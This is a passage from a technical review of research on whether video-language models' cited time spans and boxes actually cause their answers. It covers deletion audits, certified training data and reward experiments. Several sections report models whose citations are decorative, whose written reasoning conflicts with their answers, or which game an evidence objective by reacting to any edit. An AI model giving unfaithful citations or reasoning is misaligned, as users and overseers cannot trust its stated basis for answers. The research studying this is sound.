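Meng and colleagues also used the cited evidence to estimate confidence. They sampled several responses to each question and gave more weight to those with better-supported evidence. This was more accurate than a majority vote, by 1.2 points on the WorldSense benchmark and 1.0 points on VideoMMMU. The citations therefore contain some information about whether an answer is right. That information would be useful even if the model had written the citation separately from the answer, so the gain does not show whether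 the answer depends on the evidence.

### The fixed-answer audit

In temporal grounding, the span is the answer itself rather than a citation supporting it. Jin and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in the correct span depends on the frames that show the event. Locating the span is the skill that evidence labels teach most directly, so a model that learned to do it without relying on those frames would be unlikely to base its citations on the video.

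Jin and colleagues keep the answer fixed by supplying the annotated interval as though the model had written it, then measuring the probability the model assigns to each token. If researchers hide an event and ask the model for a new answer, a different interval may mean that the model needed those frames or just that it made a different guess. For the query "another person is fixing a doorknob", the annotated interval runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. Jin and colleagues black out the frames in that interval and, as a control, the same number of frames elsewhere in the video.

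Let ℓ be the average logarithm of the token probabilities. The calculation is

evidence drop = ℓ(original video) − ℓ(event blacked out)

control drop = ℓ(original video) − ℓ(other frames blacked out)

ψ = evidence drop − control drop

Γ = average of (ψ after training − ψ before training).

The average for Γ covers only questions on which both the trained model and its base localize correctly, with an IoU of at least 0.5. It therefore compares how the two models reach correct answers, not how many they get right.

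For example, in the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blacking out the event lowered ℓ by 0.12, while blacking out other frames raised it by 0.07, so ψ was 0.12 − (−0.07) = 0.19. After SFT, blacking out the event lowered ℓ by 0.10 and blacking out other frames did not change it, so ψ was 0.10. Γ was therefore 0.10 − 0.19 = −0.09.

A difference this small could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues measured how large a difference chance can produce by training pairs of models with the same method but different random seeds and comparing the models in each pair. The 95% intervals for Γ reached as far as 0.23 from zero. They call this distance the audit's resolution and treat only larger values of Γ as real effects.

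The table gives results for two models the team trained and three public ones, all based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The team's GRPO model and the three public models learned from rewards for overlap with annotated intervals. Localisation accuracy is R@0.5 on the Charades-STA test set, where the base model scored 48.0%.

| Model | Change in localisation accuracy (points) | Γ | Change in how often predictions followed a moved event (points) | Intervals returned for all-black videos (%) |
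|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | – | – | – | 12 |
| SFT | +9.4 | −0.09 | +7.0 | 78 |
| GRPO with an IoU reward | +13.6 | 0.00 | +8.7 | 32 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +16.2 | 97 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | +15.3 | 80 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +20.8 | Format allows no refusal |

Localisation accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but no model's Γ exceeded the resolution. The resolution is coarse, since a rise of 0.23 would more than double the base model's ψ. But the estimates of Γ were all within 0.1 of zero, and most stayed there when the team repeated the audit on 600 questions from other videos. The GRPO model in the table had trained on only 16 frames per video. When the team trained another at the audit's frame rate, it gained about 16 points of accuracy, and its Γ was +0.04 with one seed and −0.07 with another.

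The team also designed a training objective that directly rewards dependence on the event's frames. It raised Γ by more than 1, so the audit can detect a change.

### Finding an event without needing its frames

Some of the accuracy gain came from answering without visual evidence. Jin and colleagues found that after SFT, the model returned correct intervals for 14% of the test questions when the videos were all black, compared with 0.7% before training. Always guessing the first ten seconds also succeeds on this dataset, which suggests that a model can score well without useful frames if it has learned where events usually occur.

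However, whether a model answers black videos doesn't show whether its answers depend on the event. A model that Jin and colleagues trained to prefer real videos over damaged ones almost never answered a black video, yet its Γ was −0.03. Refusing to answer when every frame is black is much easier than noticing that one event is missing.

The models had also become better at finding events. In another test, the researchers swapped the event's frames with an equally long block from elsewhere in the same video and asked the models for the event's interval again. The three public models followed the event to its new position 15 to 21 points more often than the base model did. The increases for SFT and the team's own GRPO model were smaller and could be due to chance.

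A model can get better at following an event without depending more on the event's frames, because following the event shows only that those frames are enough to place the answer. Suppose a man walks up to a door with a screwdriver, fixes the doorknob and walks away. A model that recognises the repair will find it wherever it appears in the video. If the repair is blacked out, the same model may still work out the interval from the man's arrival and departure. Training may have improved both skills, which would leave the model as confident as before when the repair is missing.

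The results were similar when the models gave new answers to edited videos. The base model's localisation accuracy was 17.0% with the event blacked out, 69% lower than the 54.3% it reached with the same number of other frames blacked out. After SFT, accuracy was 28.5% with the event blacked out, 54% lower than the 62.0% with other frames blacked out. The fine-tuned model was right more often in both cases, but a smaller share of its correct answers needed the event.

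Most correct answers still relied on the event. Of the questions the first GRPO model had newly learned to answer, it still answered only 24% correctly with the event blacked out, compared with 88% under the control. The new answers used the video, but they depended on the event no more than the base model's correct answers did. Rescoring with new labels showed that some of the public models' lead over the base model came from matching the habits of one set of annotators.

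### Blacking out cited boxes

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy applied the same idea to boxes. Their small models receive 16 frames of a video and cite boxes in a written chain of steps. The researchers blacked out every box that a model had cited and ran it again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same sizes at random positions in the same frames. The cite gap is the difference between the shares of correct answers that became wrong:

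cite gap = share flipped by masking cited boxes − share flipped by masking random boxes.

Across five models, masking the cited boxes on CLEVRER flipped 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the control. On NExT-QA, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%. For a model trained on chains from both datasets, the cite gap was 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

One NExT-QA question is about what a baby does as a dog walks away. The model correctly answered that the baby crawls to the dog, and it cited boxes around the baby and the dog as evidence. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers blacked out those boxes and when they blacked out other areas. A reader who only checked that the boxes were on the right objects would not have discovered this.

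The test format may have made the NExT-QA gap look smaller, but the gap stayed small when Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy looked only at correct options. The models judged each of five options separately, so four of every five correct judgements were rejections of a wrong option. Hiding the baby is unlikely to make a model accept a wrong option. The gap also stayed small for answers that needed the video, for citations whose boxes all matched an object detector's output, and for controls that did not overlap the cited boxes.

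### Removing the object from every frame

A better explanation is that the cited frames were redundant. The objects named in the NExT-QA chains were typically visible in 14 of the 16 frames, while a citation covered only two. With the cited boxes masked, the baby and the dog were still visible in about 12 other frames. The model might have used the cited frames along with the rest, but it could answer without them.

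Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore removed the objects from the whole video. They used an object detector to find each object named in the chain in all 16 frames, then blacked out every match as well as the original boxes. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same sizes in the same frames but away from the objects. Masking the objects flipped 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. When they combined the separate judgements into a choice among the five options, masking the objects changed 35% of correct choices and the control changed 20%.

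Masking the objects everywhere hides much more of the video, so without the control their effect would look much larger than it is. The share of flipped answers rose from 2.3% when only the cited boxes were masked to 10.2% when the whole object was, while the control rose from 2.1% to 5.5%. The difference from the control therefore grew from 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

The models' answers thus depended on the objects they named but hardly at all on the frames they cited. Their training would lead one to expect this, because the NExT-QA labels marked an object in only a few of the frames where it appeared. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy conclude that tests should remove what a chain names, not only the location it cites. A person checking whether the baby was there could use either frame, but the citation is too specific to support a claim about which moment produced the answer.

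Masking every appearance of an object in an ordinary video can still leave clues, because the detector may miss some appearances and a model may infer what happened from a person's reaction or from the scene afterwards. ReliaNeedle leaves almost no such clues because it shows the evidence only once, but its videos are artificial, with an unrelated clip inserted in the middle. A model might cite that clip because of the abrupt change of scene.

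### Unnatural footage and written reasoning

Edited videos differ from a model's normal input, and a matched control corrects for this only if both edits are equally unusual. In temporal grounding, a black stretch that begins and ends exactly at the annotated times might hint at the answer. In the main version of the audit by Jin and colleagues, the control frames were scattered at random, so they gave no such hint. When the researchers also tried a continuous black stretch as the control, the models trained for accuracy still showed almost no change in Γ.

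Three less conspicuous edits also each gave SFT a Γ of −0.03: replacing the event with frames from another video, freezing the video on the frame before the event, and covering only the middle of each event frame with a grey box. The lack of a rise after SFT is therefore unlikely to be a reaction to black frames.

Shu and colleagues checked ReGAP without deleting anything. They gave a much larger model only the segment that each tested model had cited, or a random segment of the same length, and measured how much better it answered from the cited one. Across nine models, this produced nearly the same ranking as ReGAP (rank correlation 0.92), so the ranking is unlikely to be a side effect of cutting up videos. But this test only shows whether the cited segment contains useful evidence, and the tested model may not have used it.

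Even a large drop after deletion would not show that the written citation or reasoning produced the answer. A model could recognise the garlic, settle on "garlic", and then separately work out when the garlic appeared. Deleting those frames would remove the source of both the answer and the citation, so the model would score well on any of these tests. It would get the same score as a model that first located the event and then used that location to find the answer.

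Shu and colleagues say that ReGAP does not test whether producing the span changes the answer, and Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say that the cite gap does not test whether producing the written chain changes it. In both tests, the model writes a new response to the edited video, so its reasoning may change along with the frames. To test whether the written times or steps affect the answer, researchers need to leave the video unchanged, edit what the model wrote, and see whether its answer changes.

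## Experiments that vary the training data and the reward

Released models differ in training data, reward and output format all at once, so deletion tests on them cannot identify what made them depend less on the spans they cite. Shu and colleagues therefore trained their own models, first varying the data, then keeping the data fixed and varying the reward.

### Labels that mark unnecessary spans

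The team first checked four datasets that developers had used to train the released models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions from the full videos. For each question it got right, they deleted either the annotated span or a random segment of the same length and asked again. The last two columns give the percentage of these questions that the model still answered correctly.

| Training set | Models trained on it | Correct on full video (%) | Still correct after random deletion (%) | Still correct without annotated span (%) |
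|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA (validation set) | VideoChat-R1, VideoChat-R1.5, LOVE-R1, Video-o3 | 76.1 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| CG-Bench | LOVE-R1 | 38.4 | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Video-Thinker-10K | Video-Thinker | 63.2 | 93.8 | 81.9 |
| Seeker-173K | Video-o3 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 83.5 |

The model kept 81.9% to 90.8% of its correct answers without the annotated span, only 6 to 15 percentage points fewer than after a random deletion. Some of these answers probably came from the wording of the question, but others came from redundant footage. Shu and colleagues show three NExT-GQA questions that the model could not answer without the video but could answer without the annotated span, because the same activity continued outside it.

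Developers' checks on such data can miss this problem. In *Video-Thinker*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked Video-Thinker-10K by giving a model the times and descriptions from each piece of training reasoning. They regenerated the reasoning if the model could not reach the correct answer from these. This tests whether the cited content is sufficient, but not whether it is necessary. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) reports similar faults in CG-Bench, where the needed information often also appears outside the marked clip and some marks are inaccurate. The researchers removed these questions, along with those that had several marked clips or very long ones, and kept 1,176 of 3,000.

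A model can learn from such labels to cite a span without using it to answer. Suppose the reference response is "20 to 30 seconds, garlic", but the garlic in the cookery video stays visible in the pan for a minute after the marked span. The model can learn to give the times by recognising a cook tipping something into a pan, and to answer "garlic" from the later frames. The loss is no lower for a model that gets both from the marked frames. If the garlic were visible only during those ten seconds, the model would have to use them to do better than guessing, so the answer and the citation would at least draw on the same frames.

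### Certifying that the evidence is necessary

Shu and colleagues designed a filter called evidence certification to remove unsuitable labels. Two large models from different families, Qwen3-VL-235B and InternVL3.5-241B, act as judges. An example passes only if both judges answer correctly from the full video and from the annotated span alone, and both answer incorrectly when the span is deleted. The deletion includes an extra second on each side of the span to remove evidence at its edges. The cookery question would fail if the garlic stayed visible after the span, because the judges could answer from the later frames.

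The team applied this filter to TGR-Mix, a mixture of 20,000 examples from existing training sets, and only about 2,000 passed. Some of the rejected examples may still have had necessary spans, because an example also fails if a judge cannot answer from the full video or guesses correctly without the evidence. If both judges guessed at random among four options without the evidence, both would be wrong only 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), so the filter would reject 44% of examples whose evidence was necessary.

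Shu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the full mixture, on the certified examples, and on 2,000 examples chosen at random. They measured dependence on the cited span with ReGAP, which compares the drop in confidence after deleting that span with the drop after deleting other footage. The table's accuracy and correct-span figures are for ReliaNeedle, their benchmark of inserted clips.

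| Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Correct spans (%) | ReGAP, ReliaNeedle | ReGAP, Video-Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Full mixture, 20,000 | 58.2 | 61.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Random, 2,000 | 57.0 | 46.6 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Certified, 2,000 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Training on the full mixture improved localisation by 15 points but lowered ReGAP, a similar pattern to that in several of the released models. Training on certified examples raised ReGAP, while training on random ones lowered it, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

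This comparison has a similar purpose to the random-label control in image research, but it changes the questions as well as the labels. Two strong models can answer the certified questions from the video, so fewer of those questions are probably badly posed or have wrong reference answers. The team did not train on examples that passed only the sufficiency test or only the necessity test, so the result does not show how much each test contributes.

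### RelyGen and EviCe

The 2,000 certified examples barely changed accuracy or localisation, and existing labels could not supply many more. Shu and colleagues built RelyGen to find evidence spans for ordinary question-answer pairs, which are plentiful. It works in five steps:

1. A large model answers each question without the video, once with the options in their original order and once with the order reversed. RelyGen drops the question if both answers are correct. Reversing the options keeps questions that the model got right only because it favours, say, the first option.
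2. A language model combines the question and answer into a description of the event, such as "the cook adds garlic to the pan after the onions".
3. A third model captions the video in overlapping 30-second clips. The model from the first step reads the captions and picks up to three clips that match the description, and RelyGen adds 10 seconds on each side of them.
4. Two localisation models independently mark the event in each clip. RelyGen keeps a span only if the two marks have an IoU above 0.7, and uses the part they share. If one model marks 20 to 30 seconds and the other 21 to 31, the IoU is 9 / 11 = 0.82 and the span becomes 21 to 30.
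5. The two judges certify the span.

The resulting training set, EviCe, has 20,000 examples from twelve public datasets. About 14,600 began as question-answer pairs without spans. The other 5,400 came from datasets of timed descriptions, so a language model wrote a question about each event before the last two steps. Half of the examples use videos shorter than 81 seconds, and 31% have more than one span. A typical span lasts 5 seconds.

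When Shu and colleagues repeated their audit on EviCe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 13.6% of its correct answers after the annotated evidence was removed, compared with 94.9% after a random deletion. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. The 13.6% is probably below chance because the filter keeps only questions that both judges got wrong without the evidence, which favours questions where the most tempting guess is wrong.

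The next table compares EviCe with other data for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The uncertified RelyGen examples come from the same pipeline without its last step.

| Training examples | ReliaNeedle accuracy (%) | ReliaNeedle correct spans (%) | ReliaNeedle ReGAP | Video-Oasis accuracy (%) | Video-Oasis ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 29.8 | 0.09 |
| ReXTime, 10,000 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 0.45 | 28.2 | 0.07 |
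| Video-Thinker-10K, 10,000 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0.40 | 30.0 | 0.06 |
| RelyGen, uncertified, 20,000 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 0.42 | 30.5 | 0.07 |
| EviCe, 10,000 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 0.85 | 31.6 | 0.34 |
| EviCe, 20,000 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 1.07 | 34.2 | 0.41 |

All of the datasets improved localisation, but only EviCe raised ReGAP. The full EviCe set also added 2.2 points of accuracy on ReliaNeedle and 4.4 on Video-Oasis. The uncertified examples are the most useful comparison because they match EviCe in number and came from the same pipeline. Training on them improved localisation by 14 points but lowered ReGAP on ReliaNeedle to 0.42.

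*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) provides a check outside the artificial setting of ReliaNeedle, since it uses existing videos and questions selected by another group. It found that 54% of the questions in the source benchmarks did not require visual input or temporal context. The remaining questions are hard, and even a score of 34.2% is low, since guessing scores about 26% across the source benchmarks.

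Further training on EviCe also improved two models that already cited spans, VideoChat-R1.5 and LOVE-R1. ReGAP on ReliaNeedle rose from 0.44 to 0.99 for VideoChat-R1.5 and from 0.49 to 1.20 for LOVE-R1, and accuracy rose by 0.9 and 3.6 points respectively. Training on uncertified examples improved both models' localisation but lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for VideoChat-R1.5 and 3.2 for LOVE-R1.

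Shu and colleagues report one score per setting, so the variation across repeated training runs is unknown. However, certified data produced a higher ReGAP than uncertified data in all four comparisons: the two 2,000-example sets, the two RelyGen sets, and the further training of each existing model.

They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a model's cited spans matched the part of the video that showed what its answer described. The raters did not know which model had produced each answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rating was 3.05 before training on EviCe and 3.43 after. The ratings measure plausibility, not dependence, and with only about 50 per model, the difference could be due to chance.

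### Rewarding the answer or the overlap

For the reward experiment, Shu and colleagues used EviCe throughout. They ran SFT on a third of the examples and GRPO on the rest, with no video in both parts. A response in the wrong format earned nothing. Otherwise, the three rewards were

answer reward = accuracy + 0.1

combined reward = accuracy + 0.1 + 0.5 × IoU

overlap reward = 0.1 + 0.5 × IoU

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overlap reward takes no account of whether the answer is correct. The team also ran GRPO directly on the base model, without SFT. The results below are for the version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that cites a span and answers in one pass.

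| Training | ReliaNeedle accuracy (%) | ReliaNeedle ReGAP | Video-Oasis accuracy (%) | Video-Oasis ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 0.60 | 29.8 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, answer reward | 64.1 | 0.17 | 32.6 | 0.05 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 62.9 | 0.70 | 32.5 | 0.16 |
| GRPO, overlap reward | 64.0 | 0.54 | 30.6 | 0.15 |
| SFT on a third of EviCe | 57.2 | 1.07 | 33.0 | 0.35 |
| SFT, then answer reward | 61.2 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 0.28 |
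| SFT, then combined reward | 61.5 | 0.96 | 34.9 | 0.31 |
| SFT, then overlap reward | 60.8 | 1.15 | 34.7 | 0.44 |

After SFT, the three rewards improved accuracy by similar amounts but had different effects on dependence. ReGAP on Video-Oasis was 0.35 after SFT. The answer reward lowered it to 0.28, and the overlap reward raised it to 0.44. Without SFT, it was at most 0.16 with any of the rewards. Shu and colleagues think that SFT links the answer to the span, and that without this link GRPO improves each separately.

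They attribute the effect of the answer reward to replies that give the correct answer but misplace the span. Suppose a model gives four replies to the cookery question, and the annotated span runs from 20 to 30 seconds into the video. The table shows each reply's GRPO advantage, which is positive for replies that training makes more likely.

| Reply | Answer reward | Combined reward | Overlap reward |
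|---|---|---|---|
| "21 to 30 seconds, garlic" | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| "70 to 80 seconds, garlic" | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| "21 to 30 seconds, pepper" | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| "70 to 80 seconds, pepper" | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.0 |

The answer reward reinforces "70 to 80 seconds, garlic", which has the right answer but the wrong span, as strongly as the reply with both right. The combined reward also reinforces it, so under either reward the model can learn to answer without relying on its span. The overlap reward discourages this reply. However, it reinforces a reply with the right span whether the answer is "garlic" or "pepper", so it favours neither answer. Accuracy can still rise under this reward if SFT has already made the answer depend on the span, because a better span then leads to a better answer.

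Research on still images offers some support for this account. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained a model using GRPO, with rewards only for the answer and the format. Across seven tests of spatial reasoning, the model's written reasoning contradicted its final answer 26.1% of the time, including one case where it reasoned towards "lamp" and then answered "box".

Changes in localisation could also explain part of the result. ReGAP is highest when the cited span matches the evidence exactly, so an overlap reward could raise it just by moving the spans, even if the model still used the same frames to answer. Comparing the rewards only on questions with correct spans would help to separate this effect from a change in the frames the model uses. Shu and colleagues report ReGAP on correct spans for the overlap reward after SFT, but not for the answer reward after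 SFT.

The pattern was the same for Qwen3-VL-8B but weaker for GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family. On GLM-4.1V-9B, the overlap reward lowered ReGAP from 1.33 to 1.09 on ReliaNeedle and left it at about 0.71 on Video-Oasis, while the answer reward lowered it to 0.80 and 0.32, respectively. The overlap reward therefore preserved most of the dependence that SFT had created in this model but did not add to it.

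Greater dependence usually came with slightly lower accuracy. Shu and colleagues recommend SFT followed by the overlap reward, which improved on the base model in every case. But GRPO with the answer reward and no SFT was 1 to 4 points more accurate than this method in five of six comparisons (three models on two benchmarks). For Qwen3-VL-8B on Video-Oasis, it scored 37.1% with a ReGAP of 0.21, compared with 36.1% and 0.67 for the recommended method. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Video-Oasis, where the recommended method was 2.1 points more accurate.

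### Whether a better span gives a better answer

If an answer depends on the cited span, correcting the span should often correct the answer. Shu and colleagues tested this on ReliaNeedle by leaving the video unchanged and editing the model's output. They selected questions on which all the models in a comparison had cited the wrong part of the video. For models that answer in one pass, they replaced the written times with the true ones and let the model continue. For multi-turn models, they replaced the crop the model had requested.

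| Model | Format | Gain in accuracy with the true span (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO | One pass | 22.6 |
| GRPO without SFT | One pass | 5.6 |
| Video-Thinker | One pass | 1.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | Multi-turn | 21.4 |
| GRPO without SFT | Multi-turn | 10.7 |
| Video-o3 | Multi-turn | 3.4 |

The one-pass comparison used 128 questions, so 22.6 points is about 29 more correct answers and 1.6 points is about two. The multi-turn comparison used 103 questions. For Video-Thinker and Video-o3, the true span made about as little difference as a random span of the same length.

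The one-pass result is evidence that the times a model writes influence its answer, which deletion tests cannot provide. The multi-turn result is less specific because changing the crop also changes the frames the model receives, so the gain may come from a closer view of the event rather than from the written times.

Video-o3 had the highest ReGAP of the ten released models, yet it gained only 3.4 points. One possible reason is that it keeps the full video in its input after cropping and can still answer from the full video. *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "fake thinking", in which a model retrieves the right evidence and then gives an answer that conflicts with its reasoning. The reward used to train Video-o3 adds a bonus for accurate crops when the answer is correct, but a correct answer earns the basic reward whatever the crops show.

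SFT on EviCe also made answers depend more on incorrect spans, so a localisation error is more likely to become a wrong answer. The 22.6-point gain with the true spans means that the model had answered far fewer questions correctly with its own misplaced ones. Video-Thinker's wrong citations barely affected its answers.

Changing the span on the same question gives much stronger evidence of how the span affects accuracy than comparing questions with good and bad spans. *Moment-Video* (2026) found that three models were 12.8 to 15.6 points more accurate when they had located every necessary event, but they did this on at most 10% of questions, and those questions may have been easier. The correct span does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026), accuracy on EgoLifeQA, a set of questions about recordings made over several days, levelled off at 68.7%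 even with perfect localisation.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether training on localisation improves answers. They added up to 10,000 examples from TimeLens2-93K, a dataset for locating described events, to the GRPO stage, using only the overlap reward and keeping the number of training steps the same. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT on EviCe, accuracy on Video-Oasis rose steadily from 34.7% to 36.8% as they added more examples, and ReGAP stayed between 0.44 and 0.46. Without SFT, accuracy did not improve and ReGAP fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

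This fits the idea that better localisation helps only when answers depend on it, and it could explain why citations improved much more than answers in earlier ablations. But SFT on EviCe also gave the model practice in answering questions, so the two starting points differed in more than how much their answers depended on evidence.

### Limits of these experiments

Shu and colleagues designed the metric (ReGAP), the benchmark (ReliaNeedle) and the training data (EviCe). Certification and ReGAP both test the effect of deleting a span, so certification selects EviCe examples for something close to what ReGAP measures. The substitution test is more independent because it involves no deletion, but it still uses ReliaNeedle. Video-Oasis comes from another group. Shu and colleagues confirmed that EviCe shares no videos with ReliaNeedle, but they report no such check for Video-Oasis. They published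 on 30 November 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the work.

Models alone select the examples, and Shu and colleagues report no human check of EviCe. Lim and colleagues found that such filters can be too strict. They re-examined 1,758 questions that models could answer with the frames shuffled, and restored 804 after checking by hand that the order did matter. Certification may likewise reject good examples when a judge guesses correctly. It may also accept bad ones, because the judges receive at most 64 frames and could miss a brief second appearance of the evidence in a longer video. One judge is also a Qwen model, like most of the models that Shu and colleagues trained, and may share their weaknesses.

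Human checks of a similar filter were mostly favourable. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used models to select questions that only one part of a recording could answer, for a benchmark of recordings longer than an hour. Annotators agreed that the marked part was enough to answer 96.9% of 577 sampled questions, and that 97.1% of the two-minute windows outside it could not answer the question. But an 86-minute recording has about 43 such windows, so at that rate about one window outside the marked part would still contain the answer, on average.

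The questions are also unusual, since much ordinary footage shows the same evidence more than once. Lee and colleagues excluded questions about recurring events from their benchmark, although they describe them as natural in the real world. A low ReGAP on such questions is not necessarily a fault, because a model can reasonably use any frame that shows the evidence. This redundancy may partly explain why the one-pass version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the highest ReGAP scored 1.15 on ReliaNeedle but only 0.44 on Video-Oasis.

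## Training objectives that make answers depend on the evidence

EviCe made answers depend more on the evidence by changing the training examples while keeping the same loss. Another approach changes the loss or reward. During training, developers remove the labelled evidence from the input and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. The model does better on the objective if its answer needed the evidence. VisFIS trained small image models similarly in 2022. In 2026, Jin and colleagues used a similar method for temporal grounding in video, and several other groups used similar methods for questions about still images.

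A model can satisfy an objective like this by performing worse whenever anything is missing, whether or not it is evidence. Training therefore needs a matched control, like the one deletion tests use to rule this out.

### The placebo-controlled objective

Jin and colleagues based their objective on the audit that produces Γ, which measures how much training increases a model's dependence on the frames showing an event. As in the audit, they compute the probability of the annotated interval on three versions of the video: the original, one with the event's frames edited, and a control, or placebo, with the same number of other frames edited.

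For each version v, let r(v) be the log-probability that the model in training gives the annotated interval, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy of the base model gives it. The objective has three terms based on the edits:

evidence margin = softplus(−β × [r(original) − r(event edited)])

placebo contrast = softplus(−β × [r(others edited) − r(event edited)])

placebo bound = max(0, control drop − 1.25 × base model's control drop − 0.10).

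The function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is close to 0 when z is very negative and grows as z rises. The constant β, usually 0.1, sets the scale. The control drop is a per-token average, as in the audit.

The evidence margin is small when editing the event makes the annotated interval much less likely. The placebo contrast is small when editing the event lowers that likelihood much more than editing other frames (the control edit) does. The placebo bound penalizes a model if the control edit lowers the likelihood noticeably more than it does for the base model. Because r compares the model with its base, any drop the base model already showed does not count.

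A fourth term keeps the model accurate. It is the ordinary SFT loss on the annotated times, and its weight, α, sets how much accuracy counts relative to dependence:

total loss = α × timestamp loss + weighted sum of the three edit terms.

The table shows how the edit terms apply to three imaginary models. The annotated answer is 18 tokens long, and the control edit has no effect on the base model.

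| Model's behaviour | r, original | r, event edited | r, others edited | Evidence margin | Placebo contrast | Placebo bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only the event | 10 | −20 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Needs the event, slightly upset by any edit | 10 | −20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Equally upset by any edit | 10 | −20 | −20 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.57 |

The evidence margin is the same for all three models. The placebo contrast is much higher for the model that reacts equally to every edit, but nearly the same for the other two. Only the bound clearly penalises the model that is slightly disturbed by any edit.

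Jin and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights for each base model in one pass over 2,400 annotated examples from Charades-STA. They edited the frames in five ways: blacking them out, replacing them with frames from another video, pixelating them, replacing them with frames half the video's length away, and shuffling their order. They applied two of these edits to each example. The variety makes it harder for a model to learn to react only to black frames.

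### What happens without the controls

The team added the terms one at a time to test whether each was needed. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both drops result from blacking out the frames and are in nats (natural-logarithm units) per token. Accuracy is R@0.5 on the Charades-STA test set.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Evidence drop | Control drop | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
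| SFT | +9.4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Margin with randomly placed edits | +8.8 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Evidence margin | +6.7 | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 |
| Evidence margin and placebo contrast | −3.8 | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 |
| Full objective | +4.4 | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 |

With the evidence margin alone, the model learned to lower the answer's probability after any edit, because detecting that the video was damaged was enough to satisfy the margin. Its control drop of 1.65 means that blacking out irrelevant frames cut the probability of a typical answer token to about a fifth of its original value. Γ still rose by 0.54, because editing the event lowered the answer's probability somewhat more than editing other frames did.

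Adding the placebo contrast made the model distinguish between the two edits, but left a control drop of 0.49. The contrast depends on the difference between the two drops, so a model can satisfy it with a large evidence drop while still reacting to irrelevant edits. This model also failed to give an interval for 20% of the undamaged test videos, compared with 4% for the full objective. The problem was worse in an earlier experiment at a lower frame rate and resolution, where, without the bound, the control drop rose from 0.01 to 3.22 and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 20.3%.

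The bound reduced the control drop to 0.01, close to the base model's −0.06, and the evidence drop stayed high. It also lowered Γ from 2.05 to 1.63. Comparing models by Γ alone would therefore favor the version without the bound, even though that version reacts to irrelevant damage, so the team reports each model's control drop next to its Γ.

The row with randomly placed edits is close to the random-label control that earlier video studies lacked. The model in this row was trained with the same timestamp loss and a margin term, but the edits covered a random quarter of each video instead of the annotated event. Its accuracy rose by 8.8 points, more than with correctly placed edits, but Γ did not rise. Correct placement therefore mattered for dependence but was not needed for the accuracy gain.

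### The cost in accuracy

Raising α gives more weight to the annotated times, which increases accuracy and reduces dependence. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | +2.1 | +2.03 |
| α = 0.5 | +4.4 | +1.63 |
| α = 1 | +6.7 | +1.03 |
| SFT only | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| α = 0.5, with 4,800 examples | +8.1 | +2.78 |

Every setting improved on the base model, but none matched SFT on the same 2,400 examples. Doubling the examples at α = 0.5 raised the accuracy gain to 8.1 points and Γ to 2.78, but SFT on the larger set gained 13.0 points, still about 5 points more. SFT also takes only about two thirds as long to train, because the full objective processes more edited videos.

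The effect on accuracy varied widely between base models. At α = 0.5, Γ rose by similar amounts in all five:

| Base model | Accuracy before (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | +4.4 | +1.63 |
| TimeZero | 67.7 | +0.5 | +1.40 |
| Time-R1 | 60.1 | +0.9 | +1.46 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 66.8 | −2.7 | +1.43 |
| TimeLens-8B | 41.7 | +20.9 | +1.36 |

TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1 had already learned from rewards for overlap, so they had less to gain from the annotated times. The 20.9-point rise for TimeLens-8B came mostly from a change in the length of its predicted intervals. Its developers had trained it on annotations that followed different conventions, and when Jin and colleagues set all of its predicted intervals to 8 seconds, without any further training, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 67.8%.

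A higher α does not always prevent a loss of accuracy. With α = 1, Time-R1 lost 8.4 points because it stopped giving an interval for about a fifth of the questions. It was more accurate than before on the questions it did answer.

### Adding the objective to an overlap reward

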